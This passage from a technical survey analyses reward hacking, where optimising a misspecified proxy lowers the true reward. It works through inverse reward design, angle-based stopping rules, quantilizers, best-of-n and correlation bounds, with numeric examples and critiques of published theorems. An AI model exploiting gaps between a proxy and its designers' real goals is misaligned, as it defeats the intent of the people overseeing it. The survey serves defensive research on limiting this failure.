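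They also argue that the explanation people would find sensible is more complex than degenerate ones, such as one in which the person wants nothing and just follows the policy. This argument is weaker, because they give good reasons to think that human biases are complicated, but not that some shorter program produces human behaviour without mentioning goals. The sign flip doesn't depend on it. They conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about goals and rationality, which no amount of observed behaviour can supply.

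Writing a proxy is also behaviour, and designers with opposite goals could behave the same way. A competent designer who wants the machine to run could write the same proxy as a designer who wants it to stay off but always acts against their own goals.

### Treating the proxy as a clue

Nobody expects to meet the perverse designer. People write proxies, or label the data that proxies are learned from, with the true goal in mind, so the choice of proxy is evidence about that goal. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, made this into a method of inference. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a given proxy if optimising it produces truly good behaviour in the environment the designer had in mind. Write J(w, p) for the true return, if the true reward is w, of the behaviour that proxy p produces in that training environment. Then

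P(p | w) = exp( β J(w, p) ) / Σ exp( β J(w, p′) )

where the sum runs over every proxy p′ the designer could have written. The number β describes the designer's skill. At β = 0 the designer picks a proxy at random, and at a very high β almost always picks the best one. Multiplying this likelihood by a prior over true rewards and rescaling gives a posterior, P(w | p).

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' main example is a robot whose designer rewards it for reaching a target and staying off the grass. The training map has no lava, so the designer never thinks about it. When the robot meets lava after deployment, the proxy's value for it is arbitrary, and a robot that takes the proxy literally may drive in. Under inverse reward design, the robot infers that any value for lava would have produced the same behaviour on the training map, so the proxy is no evidence about lava. It then plans for the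 worst of the true rewards it considers plausible, and goes around the lava. They note that the same caution would also make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

The idle-or-working machine shows how this gives a bound. Suppose the designers had three proxies to choose from: the one they wrote, a reward for steady work, and a reward for idling. Fully optimising these produces constant switching, steady work and idling, respectively. The candidate true rewards are the first three in the table above, each with a prior probability of one third, and β is 1.

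| Candidate true reward | Angle | Return from switching | From steady work | From idling | Likelihood of the proxy | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The proxy itself | 0° | 1.33 | 1.25 | 0 | 0.46 | 53% |
| Steady work | 44° | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0.26 | 30% |
| Work without stoppages | 90° | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.14 | 16% |

The first likelihood, for example, is e^1.33 / (e^1.33 + e^1.25 + e^0) = 0.46. The posterior probability that the angle is at most 44° is 84%, so 44° is an 80% credible bound. A 95% credible bound has to be 90°. Either would be far better than 180°, even though nobody has observed the true reward.

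The posterior may be more useful than the bound. Averaging the three candidates by their posterior probabilities gives a new proxy, under which steady work returns 1.13 and constant switching only 0.63. Switching gains just 0.08 if the original proxy is exactly right and loses at least 1 point otherwise. In a proof, Aouad and colleagues use the more general fact that if the proxy is the posterior mean of the true reward given the data, any policy chosen from those data has the same expected proxy reward and true reward. Optimising such a proxy therefore creates no gap on average, however strong the optimisation, provided the probabilities are right.

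How much we can infer from the designers' choice of proxy depends on the training environment. If they had in mind a trial machine that cannot stop once it has started, the proxy they wrote and the reward for steady work produce the same behaviour. The posterior is then 32%, 36% and 31%, almost the same as the prior, and raising β only brings it closer.

### What the bound inherits

The bound depends on the prior, the list of candidates and the model of the designer, and the proxy provides very little evidence for checking any of them. If the prior for work without stoppages is 60% and the other two candidates get 20% each, the probability of an angle of at most 44° falls from 84% to 63%. If the proxy's negative is added as a fourth candidate and all four have equal priors, its posterior probability is 17% and the 95% bound goes back to 180°. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that their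 method needs a prior that gives weight to something close to the true reward.

The assumed skill of the designer matters as much. Raising β from 1 to 3 increases the posterior probability that the proxy is exactly right from 53% to 91% and lowers the 90% credible bound to 0°. But the designers in this example wanted steady work, which is 44° from the proxy. We can't tell from the proxy which β is correct, because its overall probability is similar under both, at 0.29 and 0.20. Changing the sign of both β and the true reward leaves every likelihood unchanged, so only the assumption that β is positive rules out the perverse designer.

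The list of proxies the designer could have written is another assumption, which *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) treats as known. But in the example, the designers' log mostly recorded starts, so perhaps they had no way to reward steady work. Without that option, and with β still at 3, the probability that the proxy is exactly right falls from 91% to 45%, and the 90% bound becomes 44°, which is correct.

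Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, simulated robots that learned from demonstrations but were mistaken about which options the person had considered. In one simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and so walked through lava. The robot assumed that she had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava, and it inferred a badly wrong reward. In randomised tests the median loss was zero for every type of mistake, but a few cases had very large losses. In the worst case the robot inferred the opposite of the true reward. A mistake about the options is easy to detect if the person chooses something that the robot thought impossible, but otherwise the choice contains no evidence of the mistake.

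Collecting more proxies helps only if their errors are independent. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has the designer write a separate proxy for each of several environments, and combines the proxies by assuming that each depends only on the true reward and its own environment. Suppose the idle-or-working designers write the same proxy for ten machines that all have the same faulty log. Even with β = 1, the posterior probability that the proxy is exactly right is now 99.7%, and the best policy under the posterior mean is constant switching.

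There is some evidence on how much a wrong model of the person matters. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that wrongly assuming a noisily rational person did far more damage to reward inference than the irrationality itself. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved results in both directions for learning from demonstrations:

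- With continuous actions, the assumed model can be as close as you like to the person's real behaviour in every state, and the squared error in the inferred reward parameters can still exceed half the largest possible value. The proof alters the person's behaviour at exactly the recorded actions, which is unlikely to happen by accident.
- If behaviour responds smoothly to reward (technically, if both policies are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters), the expected squared error is at most 2/c times the average KL divergence between the person and the model, where c measures the strength of the log-concavity.

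The second result is encouraging, and the accompanying experiments with simulated and human data support it. But to get a number from it, a designer must know how far the model is from a real person acting on the true reward, which is another bound of the kind the designer was looking for.

Everitt and colleagues found that even an agent that uses observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can do very badly. They gave it an easy task, in which it can reach any state and stay there, many states are truly good, and at most two are corrupt. With ten states that might be corrupt, its worst-case regret still approaches 0.9 per step, out of a maximum reward of 1. Once the agent has observed the reward in every state, it settles in the state it thinks best. But the same observations fit a world where that state is the worst and the state with the lowest observed reward is the best. The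 agent may still do well on average if its prior is good.

The agent in their model can overcome false readings if it has a second source of readings. If at most q states give false readings, and the agent can learn about each state's reward from more than 2q different states, a majority vote is always right. A careful human evaluation of a situation the agent isn't currently in could provide such a reading, but that would be access to the true reward, not information already in the proxy.

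### How much a proxy would have to convey

Marklund and colleagues also treat the proxy as evidence about the true reward, and ask how much it must convey before a very capable system can safely optimise it. They measure this by mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the proxy reduces uncertainty about the true reward. Suppose full optimisation of the proxy achieves, on average, at least a true reward of V, the safety threshold. They prove that

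I(true reward; proxy) ≥ (1/p) · KL( Bern(V) ‖ Bern(u) )

where Bern(x) is a coin that lands heads with probability x. The number p is the chance that a system that knows its environment can bring about a particular outcome, averaged over environments, for the outcome where this chance is highest. The number u is the average true reward from optimising the best reward function anyone could choose without information, plus half a standard deviation.

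The 1/p appears because nobody knows in advance which outcomes will be attainable. The proxy has to pick out a good outcome among whichever ones turn out to be, so it needs something like a contingency plan with 1/p entries. The KL term is roughly the number of bits each entry requires. If V is 0.5, u is 0.001 and p is one in a million, each entry requires about 4 bits and the proxy must convey about 4 million bits in total. A comparison between two answers conveys at most one bit, so the designer would need at least that many comparisons.

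That is a lot of data, but not impossible. For a coding agent that runs a power grid, Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger numbers, with perhaps terabytes to specify one outcome and perhaps millions or billions of outcomes for the plan. But the terabytes are for describing one outcome in full. By their own analysis, the KL term depends on how many bits it takes to pick out some safe outcome, which is about 20 if one outcome in a million is safe. That number would reach terabytes only if safe outcomes were almost unimaginably rare.

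The theorem also assumes that an outcome's attainability is independent of its value, and that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so someone who learns that one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next. In a second theorem, Marklund and colleagues let groups of outcomes share a reward, and p becomes the chance of reaching a group. They argue that p stays tiny if similar outcomes are attainable in the same environments. This seems plausible for narrow groups, but a broad group, such as every future in which the grid stays up, will nearly always contain an attainable outcome, which makes 1/p close to 1.

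Without observing the true reward, a designer can count the bits of information about their preferences that went into a proxy. If the assumptions hold and there are too few bits, fully optimising the proxy is unsafe on average. Having enough bits doesn't show that it is safe, because a huge dataset can still convey very little about the true reward.

Moderate optimisation of a proxy may still help even when the proxy conveys too little information for full optimisation. Marklund and colleagues prove that, for any positive number of bits, there is a proxy conveying no more than that many bits for which some intermediate strength of optimisation beats the best uninformed policy. They assume only that policies which look equally good in advance sometimes turn out to differ. The theorem doesn't specify what that strength is.

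## The case for assuming a bound: a stopping rule based on the angle between rewards

A designer who can't derive an error bound from the proxy can still assume one. Karwowski and colleagues assume a bound, θ, on the projected angle between the proxy and the true reward, set to the largest angle the designer considers possible. From θ they derive a test for each step of training. A step that passes cannot lower any reward within θ of the proxy, so the designer doesn't need to know which of these rewards is the true one.

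### How the projection works

The entries of an occupancy measure cannot vary independently. The idle-or-working machine, for example, can be working at one step only if it started or continued working at the step before, so the total weight on the working state must be half the combined weight on those two actions. Constraints like this hold for every policy and confine the occupancy measures to a flat surface with |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. With two states and two actions, the surface is a plane in four-dimensional space, and the machine's triangle of policies lies in that plane.

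A reward vector usually points partly along this surface and partly away from it. The part that points away is a trivial reward, which gives every policy the same return, and the projection M removes it. M turns the machine's proxy (0, 1, ¼, 0) into (−0.45, 0.275, 0.075, 0.1), and the part it removes has a return of exactly 0.9 under every policy. The true reward (−1, 0, 1, 0) becomes (−0.9, 0.3, 0.9, −0.3).

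The projected angle is the ordinary angle between the two projected vectors:

cos θ = (MR₀ · MR₁) / (‖MR₀‖ ‖MR₁‖)

Here R₀ is the true reward, R₁ is the proxy and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. For the machine, cos θ = 0.525 / (1.342 × 0.542) = 0.722, so θ is about 44 degrees. The angle between the original vectors is 80 degrees, so nearly half of the apparent disagreement cannot affect how policies are ranked.

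### Why the true return can fall at a boundary

Steepest ascent moves the policy in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest without leaving the polytope. A starting policy that gives every action some probability lies inside the polytope and can move in any direction along the surface, so steepest ascent at first moves in exactly the direction of the projected proxy. Each unit of distance in that direction changes the true return by ‖MR₀‖ cos θ, so the true return rises at first whenever θ is below 90 degrees.

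The path reaches a boundary when the probability of some action falls to zero. It then turns and follows the boundary in the direction closest to the projected proxy. For the machine, the path from the coin-tosser covers 0.90 units before it reaches the edge where the machine is never idle. Over that distance, the proxy return rises by 0.54 per unit and the true return by 0.97. After the turn, the path runs at 83 degrees to the projected proxy, so the proxy return rises by only 0.07 per unit. The true return falls by 0.80 per unit.

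A turn doesn't always lower the true return. According to Karwowski and colleagues, it can only if θ is larger than the angle between the projected proxy and the perpendicular to the boundary. For the machine that angle is 7 degrees, so the return on a true reward 44 degrees from the proxy can fall. But suppose a technician wants to wear out the starter motor, so the true reward is (0, 1, 0, 0), which counts starts. This reward is 22 degrees from the proxy but on the other side of it. Its return rises from 1.21 to 1.33 along the same edge. Karwowski and colleagues note in a summary on the Alignment Forum that a designer who sees only the proxy can't tell which case they are in.

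A longer path may meet many boundaries and turn at each one. The proxy gain per unit of distance never rises from one straight segment to the next. If a later segment were steeper than the one before it, a straight line cutting the corner would also be steeper than the earlier segment. Because the polytope is convex, that line would lie inside it, and steepest ascent would have taken it. The angle between the path and the proxy therefore widens as optimisation continues, which makes a decline in the true reward more likely.

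### The test for a single step

Suppose training moves from policy A to policy B, which has a higher proxy return. Let α be the angle between this step and the projected proxy reward. Per unit of distance, the proxy return rises by ‖MR₁‖ cos α. The true return changes by ‖MR₀‖ times the cosine of the angle between the step and the projected true reward, so it falls if that angle is more than 90 degrees.

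The designer doesn't know the angle between the step and the true reward, but it can't be more than α + θ, because the step is α from the proxy and the proxy is at most θ from the true reward. If α + θ is 90 degrees or less, no reward within θ can fall. If α + θ is more than 90 degrees, at least one does, namely the reward we get by tilting the proxy by θ directly away from the step. So some reward within θ falls exactly when α is greater than 90° − θ, which is the same as cos α < sin θ. Multiplying both sides by the length of the projected proxy gives Theorem 1 of *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. Some reward within θ of the proxy falls on the step from A to B if and only if

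( J₁(B) − J₁(A) ) / ‖η(B) − η(A)‖ < sin(θ) ‖MR₁‖

where J₁ is the proxy return and η the occupancy measure. The left side is the proxy gain per unit of distance.

Karwowski and colleagues state the theorem for angles up to 180 degrees, but it holds only up to 90. Beyond that, every step lowers some reward within θ of the proxy, yet sin θ shrinks. The formula therefore gives the same threshold at 120 degrees as at 60, and would allow unsafe steps.

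The stopping rule is a corollary of the theorem. Before each step, the designer compares the proxy gain per unit of distance with sin(θ)‖MR₁‖, and stops at the first step where the gain is lower. If the true reward is within θ of the proxy, the true return cannot have fallen up to that point. Implementations should follow the corollary, because the printed pseudocode reverses the inequality and would continue training when it should stop.

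The corollary also assumes concavity, meaning that the proxy gain per unit of distance never rises from one step to the next. Steepest ascent satisfies this. For an algorithm that doesn't, the true return still cannot fall before the stopping point, but the rule may stop too early because safe steps might follow an unsafe one.

According to the corollary, if the condition holds, the stopping point has the highest worst-case true return of any policy on the path. This is true when steepest ascent stops at its first boundary and we count gains over the starting policy. It isn't true in general, because the next step lowers the return under some reward within θ, but that reward needn't be the one with the lowest return so far, so the lowest return can still rise.

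Karwowski and colleagues also derive a training objective for finding the policy with the best worst case among all policies, instead of stopping along one path. It favours occupancy measures that extend far in the direction of the projected proxy and penalises any sideways component, with a weight proportional to tan θ. They tested only the stopping rule experimentally.

### A worked example

Suppose the projected proxy has length 1, and three successive steps raise the proxy return by 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4 per unit of distance.

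| Step | Proxy gain per unit of distance | Angle to the proxy (α) | Largest θ for which the step is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0° | 90° |
| Second | 0.7 | 46° | 44° |
| Third | 0.4 | 66° | 24° |

If the designer assumes θ is 30 degrees, the threshold is sin 30° = 0.5, and the rule stops before the third step. At 45 degrees the threshold is 0.707, so the rule stops before the second step, whose gain falls short of the threshold by less than 0.01. At 90 degrees the threshold is 1, and the rule gives no assurance for any step with a gain below 1, so steepest ascent has to stop at the first boundary.

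The rule is very cautious because the theorem covers only whether some reward could fall, not how many could or how far. Suppose θ is 45 degrees at the second step and every candidate for the true reward has a projected length of 1. The step then changes the true return by between −0.01 and +1.00 per unit of distance, depending on which candidate is the true reward, so stopping avoids a possible loss of 0.01 but gives up a possible gain of 1.00. For the third step with θ at 30 degrees, the range is −0.11 to +0.80. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that most of the rewards within θ would keep rising just after the stopping point.

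### What the experiments tested

Karwowski and colleagues used four kinds of small simulated environment:

- Grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, on which an agent walks towards a corner.
- Grids with a cliff along the bottom row, where an agent next to the edge has a 50% chance of slipping.
- Environments of 2 to 512 states with random transitions.
- Trees, in which each action leads to a different branch.

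In each environment they drew two random reward functions. They treated the first as the true reward and mixed it with the second in varying proportions to make ten proxies. They then optimised each proxy with increasing strength, starting from nearly random behaviour, and recorded the true return along the way. They repeated this with different discount factors and different shares of the rewards set to zero. This gave the 30,400 data points behind their finding that the true return falls in 19.3% of cases.

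Declines were more severe on average when the angle was larger, but the relationship was weak. In a follow-up with random environments, the angle explained about 8% of the variation in the size of the decline. The angle limits what can go wrong, but the size of the decline also depends on where the boundaries are and on which side of the proxy the true reward lies.

With the stopping rule, the true return never declined. The theorem predicts this, but the experiment was still a useful check because the researchers used two other optimisation methods to approximate steepest ascent, which took too much compute to run exactly. The table below shows how much true reward was lost by using the rule with one of these methods, compared with optimising the proxy fully. The results for the other method are similar.

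| Environment | Average loss | Median loss | Largest gain from stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 44% | 44% | 14% |
| Grid with a penalty-free path | 41% | 36% | 62% |
| Plain grid | 29% | 21% | 21% |
| Tree | 20% | 10% | 49% |
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% | 43% |

In every type of environment, some runs lost practically all of the reward. The average loss over all runs comes to 26%, so a designer who wanted the highest average true return in these environments would have done better without the rule. The loss was smaller when θ was small. Karwowski and colleagues found the size of the loss somewhat surprising, and recommend the rule mainly for cases where avoiding a decline is essential.

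The experimenters calculated θ from the true reward, which they had generated themselves. The rule therefore always had the correct angle, and the results are no evidence that a designer could supply it. The results probably also understate how much true reward early stopping would give up in practice, since a designer unsure of the angle would have to assume a larger one and stop sooner.

The rule is also hard to apply to large systems because it requires the distance between occupancy measures, and a language model's occupancy measure has an entry for every possible next token after every possible text. Designers can estimate occupancy measures from sample runs, but Karwowski and colleagues warn that this may be resource-intensive and noisy. One commenter on their forum summary also doubts that reinforcement learning on language models resembles steepest ascent at all. Theorem 1 doesn't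 depend on steepest ascent, because it applies to any two policies, including two checkpoints from an ordinary training run. But without steepest ascent, the first step isn't guaranteed to pass the test.

### A bound on regret, and where it fails

For regret against the best policy, which the stopping rule's guarantee leaves open, Karwowski and colleagues offer Proposition 5. If both rewards have length 1, their bound is

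regret ≤ diameter − ‖η(n) − η(0)‖ cos θ

where the diameter is the largest distance between any two occupancy measures in the polytope, η(0) is the starting point and η(n) is the stopping point. The diameter limits how much true return there was to gain, and the second term is meant to be the amount already gained.

The bound is loose even for the idle-or-working machine. Its polytope has a diameter of 2.49, and the path to the edge is 0.90 long. With rewards scaled to a projected length of 1, the bound is 2.49 − 0.90 × 0.722 = 1.84, or 2.47 in the machine's original units. The actual regret at the edge is only 0.625. The largest possible regret is 3, so the proposition guarantees only that the machine loses no more than 82% of that maximum.

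The bound also moves in the wrong direction if training continues. Once the machine switches constantly, its distance from the starting point has grown to 1.07 and the bound has fallen to 2.31, but the actual regret has risen to 1. The proof treats all movement away from the start as progress at an angle of θ to the true reward. This is correct on the first straight segment, where the path follows the projected proxy, but after a turn, further movement may lower the true return.

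A single choice among three actions can violate the bound. Suppose the proxy gives the actions 1.1, −2 and 0.9, while the true reward gives them −1, −1 and 2, so the angle θ between the rewards is about 63 degrees. The starting policy picks each action with equal probability. Steepest ascent on the proxy first eliminates the second action, then shifts towards the first until the policy always chooses it, although that action is tied for worst under the true reward. With both rewards scaled to length 1, the regret is 1.22, which exceeds the bound of 1.05 from Proposition 5.

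If the designer stops at the first boundary, as the rule requires here, the regret is 0.63 and the bound is 1.23, so the proposition holds. But the best and worst policies in this example differ by 1.22, so every policy satisfies a bound of 1.23.

One repair is to treat each straight segment separately and take its length times cos(α + θ) as its minimum gain. This bound is valid on every segment, but even looser. It is 1.82 after full optimisation in the three-action example. The problem is worse in larger environments, because the diameter is hard to compute and the simple substitute that Karwowski and colleagues suggest, 2/(1 − γ), is 200 when the discount factor γ is 0.99.

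### What happens if the assumed angle is wrong

Assuming too large an angle reduces performance, but the guarantee still holds. In the three-step example, a designer whose proxy is 20 degrees from the true reward could safely take all three steps. If they assume 45 degrees to be careful, they take only the first.

The guarantee doesn't hold if the assumed angle is too small. For the machine, a designer who assumes any angle from just over 7 degrees up to 90 stops at the edge. One who assumes 5 degrees continues to constant switching, as if there had been no rule.

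The geometry limits the damage from a small underestimate. The rule only allows steps at an angle of up to 90° − θ to the proxy. If the real angle between the rewards is θ + δ, those steps are at most 90° + δ from the true reward. If the projected true reward has length 1, the true return can fall by at most sin δ per unit of distance, which is 0.09 for δ = 5° and 0.34 for δ = 20°. But a designer who has underestimated the angle won't usually know by how much, and even a slow decline adds up over a long path.

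θ is also hard to judge intuitively. The angle depends partly on how the designer describes the environment. Listing the third action twice in the three-action example, as though two buttons did the same thing, reduces the angle from 63 to 58 degrees without changing the task. In a large environment, two random reward functions are almost always nearly perpendicular. With 10,000 dimensions, almost no random reward is within 85 degrees of a given proxy, so assuming θ is 45 degrees is a strong claim about the designer's skill, even though it might sound cautious.

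Karwowski and colleagues suggest choosing θ based on how the reward was learned and how much data was used, or estimating it directly if there is an expensive way to evaluate the true reward, such as expert judgement.

### What a conditional guarantee is worth

The main argument for assuming a bound is that it replaces a vague worry about the proxy with a single number that other people can dispute. The angle between a step and the proxy depends only on the environment and the proxy, so before choosing the number, the designer can calculate how accurate the proxy would have to be for each step to be safe, as in the last column of the three-step table.

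For the machine, the first stretch is safe if the true reward is within 90 degrees of the proxy, and the second only if it is within 7 degrees. A designer who knows that the log mostly records starts would probably not assume a bound as small as 7 degrees, and doesn't have to choose between 30 and 60, because the rule stops at the same edge for either. It also stops there for both bounds from the previous section, where a model of how the designers chose their proxy gave an 80% credible bound of 44 degrees and a 95% bound of 90.

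A designer can also use the rule to decide when it is worth learning more about the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues sketch a procedure that pauses whenever the next step fails the test, obtains a better proxy with a smaller θ, and continues. They prove that the procedure ends at the best policy if some source can keep supplying better proxies with correct bounds until the angle shrinks to zero.

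One commenter on the forum summary by Karwowski and colleagues objects that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, not approximation. When the British offered a reward for dead snakes, the number of dead snakes was a reasonable measure of success while people hunted wild ones, but it became useless once people began to farm them. This isn't a counterexample to the theorem, because θ has to account for every possible policy, including snake farming. But it gives good reason to doubt that anyone could justify a small θ, since officials who had only ever seen hunters would have had little reason to think the angle was large.

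A less demanding assumption is that the proxy is r-correlated, meaning that it has correlation r with the true reward across only the situations that the base policy encounters. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) assume a value for r and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst reward that has this correlation with the proxy. A correlation is also the cosine of an angle, once we subtract each reward's average and weight situations by how often the base policy encounters them. A correlation of 0.4 corresponds to 66 degrees. The worst reward can be arbitrarily low in situations that the base policy never encounters, so the guarantee applies only to policies that avoid them.

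The designer still has to choose r, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to do this. In each of five simulated tasks, they tried several values and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return, such as 0.3 for traffic control and 0.9 for managing blood glucose. But the worst-case return depends only on the proxy, the policies and the assumed r, so this procedure can't reveal that the real correlation is lower than the assumed r. Liu and colleagues point out that Laidlaw and colleagues chose r using the true return, which a designer normally can't do.

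A wrong r may not hurt performance much on average. In the traffic simulation and a pandemic policy simulation, Liu and colleagues scored their trained policies on 1,000 sampled rewards at each of several correlations, without retraining. The policies had higher average returns than those from Laidlaw and colleagues' method across a wide range of correlations. This is encouraging, but an average over sampled rewards is weaker evidence than a worst-case result.

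Liu and colleagues also worry that allowing for every reward with the right correlation makes the policy too cautious, so in one version of their method they consider only rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as speed and acceleration in the traffic simulation. This raised the worst-case return among rewards built from those features, but the advantage shrank when they scored the policy on other features.

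## The case for bounding the error near ordinary behaviour

A proxy that is badly wrong in some situations may still be roughly right in the ones a system normally meets. A designer might therefore bound the error only for the base policy's behaviour and keep the optimised policy close to the base policy. This doesn't remove every conflict between the proxy and the true reward, as Skalse and colleagues showed, but it can limit the harm from those conflicts.

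### How fast the error can grow

Let Q be the base policy's distribution over outcomes, such as a chatbot's answers to a question, and let P be the distribution after optimisation. Suppose optimisation makes no outcome more than C times as likely, so P(x) ≤ C · Q(x) for every outcome x. Then the average absolute error of the proxy grows at most C-fold:

Σ P(x) |error(x)| ≤ C · Σ Q(x) |error(x)|

The proof takes one line because each term on the left is at most C times the matching term on the right. It doesn't require a limit on the largest error or any assumption about where the errors occur.

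In best-of-n sampling, C is at most n. The procedure can only return an answer that appears among its n draws, and the probability that a given answer appears among them is at most n times its probability in a single draw.

Taylor's quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of the base distribution. This multiplies the probability of each outcome in that fraction by 1/q and drops the rest, so C is at most 1/q. MIRI's announcement gives the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market, whose goal doesn't include avoiding a crash. If one in a million ordinary trading strategies would cause a crash, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a one in 10,000 chance of picking one, however well those strategies score.

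Suppose the proxy's average error under the base policy is 0.01 and the designer can tolerate an average of 0.1. Then C can be at most 10, which allows best-of-10 sampling or a quantilizer with q = 0.1. The quantilizer's average error reaches 0.1 if the error is 0.1 throughout the best-scoring tenth of outcomes and zero elsewhere. In that case, best-of-10 would have an average error of only 0.065, because 35% of the time none of its ten draws falls in that tenth.

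This also gives the designer a guarantee about the true reward. No outcome's probability rises by more than C − 1 times its original value, so when C is at least 2, the true gain over the base policy is at least the proxy gain minus (C − 1) times the average error. If the average error is 0.01 and best-of-10 (C = 10) raises the average proxy score by 0.3, it raises the average true score by at least 0.21.

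The trade-off between proxy score and possible error worsens as selection gets stronger. If proxy scores follow a normal distribution, picking from the top 10% raises the average score by 1.75 standard deviations, from the top 1% by 2.67, and from the top 0.1% by 3.37. Each tenfold increase in selectivity adds less to the score than the one before, but makes the limit on the error ten times larger.

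### The lower bound from correlation

The density ratio C depends on the single outcome whose probability grows by the largest factor. Laidlaw and colleagues instead use the chi-squared divergence, which averages these ratios, and describe the proxy by its correlation r with the true reward. To calculate r, they normalise each reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits, by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, and then average the product of the two normalised rewards.

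Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this definition matches how people write proxies. A traffic engineer who chooses average speed as a proxy is picturing ordinary drivers, among whom higher speeds go with shorter commutes. The definition also covers learned proxies. They prove that if a reward model's mean squared error under the base policy is at most ε times the variance of the true reward, then the correlation r is at least 1 − ε. Their argument supports the slightly better figure of √(1 − ε), so an error of 36% of the variance means a correlation of at least 0.8.

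Let x be the proxy gain over the base policy, in standard deviations of the proxy, and let χ² be the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures, scaled to add up to 1. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( x − √(1 − r²) · √χ² )

where the true gain is in standard deviations of the true reward. The bound requires that the optimised policy never does anything the base policy never does. Liu and colleagues later found a sharper version by solving for the worst true reward with correlation r:

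true gain ≥ r·x − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − x²)

They use Lagrange multipliers, but a shorter derivation writes the normalised true reward as r times the normalised proxy plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder. The remainder is whatever the proxy misses. Under the base policy, it has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the proxy. The true gain is therefore r·x plus √(1 − r²) times the change in the remainder, and the designer doesn't know that change.

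Chi-squared divergence limits that change. It is the sum of (P − Q)²/Q over all outcomes, which is the squared length of the move from the base policy Q to the optimised policy P, with changes in rare behaviour weighted more heavily. The component of this move along the proxy is x, so by Pythagoras's theorem the rest of the move has length √(χ² − x²). In the worst case, the rest of the move is directly opposite to the remainder, which gives the bound.

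Suppose x = 1 and χ² = 1.5. If r is 0.8, the sharper bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.38, and Laidlaw and colleagues' bound guarantees at least 0.33. If r is 0.5, the sharper bound allows a loss of up to 0.11, and theirs allows up to 0.12. Both bounds cross zero at the same correlation, here 0.58, so whenever one guarantees that a policy is at least as good as the base policy, the other does too. The sharper bound only gives a better estimate of the gain.

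Laidlaw and colleagues add a corollary that bounds the optimised policy's regret against the best policy. If the base policy's true reward falls short of the best policy's by at most some amount, the optimised policy's falls short by at most that amount minus the guaranteed gain. The bound is useful only to a designer who already has a good base policy.

### A stopping rule, and why r decides the answer

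Both bounds are at least zero exactly when

x / √χ² ≥ √(1 − r²)

A designer can calculate the left side without the true reward, so the inequality can serve as a stopping rule, with optimisation continuing only while it holds. The rule has the same geometry as Karwowski and colleagues' test. If r is the cosine of θ, and x/√χ² is the cosine of the angle α between the move and the proxy, the rule allows the move when α + θ is at most 90 degrees. Here the move is the whole change from the base policy, rather than a single training step as in their test.

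For best-of-n sampling, the designer can turn the rule into a limit on n. Mroueh (2024) proves in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that the chi-squared divergence of best-of-n from its base policy is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), and that its KL divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. The table applies the sharper bound, assuming that proxy scores follow a normal distribution.

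| n | Proxy gain (x) | χ² | Guaranteed true gain if r = 0.8 | If r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.78 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.26 | 0.40 | −0.42 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 49.25 | −1.93 | −4.42 |

With r = 0.8, the guaranteed gain is highest at n = 5 and stays positive up to n = 21. With r = 0.5, it is highest at n = 2 and stays positive only up to n = 5. These are worst-case figures, because the bound also covers proxies whose errors are concentrated among their highest-scoring answers. If the true reward and the proxy were jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8, best-of-100 would gain 2.0 standard deviations of true reward.

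The three-answer example from the first section has such a proxy, since its rare worst answer gets the highest score. The base policy's average quality is 0.743. Best-of-4 raises it to 0.844, but from n = 19 onwards the average is below the base policy's because the bad answer turns up among the draws too often. The correlation is 0.88. With so few answers, the sharper bound equals the true gain at every n, so a designer who knew the correlation could find the best n and the point where sampling starts to do harm.

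A designer who assumed a correlation of 0.95 would accept every n up to 35. At n = 35 the rule would still indicate a gain, but the average quality is 0.65, well below the base policy's.

Mroueh's formulas can overstate how far best-of-n moves when there are few possible answers. In the three-answer example, KL divergence cannot exceed 3.91, the value for always giving the rare answer, but the formula gives 5.91 at n = 1,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares the same KL formula with exact values and proposes an estimator that never exceeds the formula's value. If the designer uses the formulas anyway, the only harm is stopping too soon.

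### When the bound never leaves zero

The rule can also exclude every improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any r between 0 and 1 there is a task where some policy beats the base policy on both rewards without doing anything new, but the lower bound is never above zero. They also prove that for any such r there is a task where maximising the bound leads to the best policy. They found no general condition that separates the two cases.

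The idle-or-working machine is one of the discouraging cases. The correlation between its proxy and true rewards is 0.43 under the coin-tossing policy, so x/√χ² would have to reach 0.90 for the rule to allow a different policy, and no policy gets above 0.68. The rule would therefore keep the machine tossing coins, even though every policy on the path of steepest ascent has a higher true return.

Part of the problem is that r is affected by components of the rewards that give every policy the same return and so cannot change any policy's gain. If we remove these components from both rewards, in the way that leaves the least variance under the base policy, the machine's correlation rises to 0.86. The bound then guarantees that constant switching beats the coin-tosser by at least 0.5, which is exactly what it gains. For a chatbot, which can't choose its prompts, this means subtracting the average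 reward for each prompt. A designer would do better to estimate r after this subtraction.

### Small changes to actions can add up

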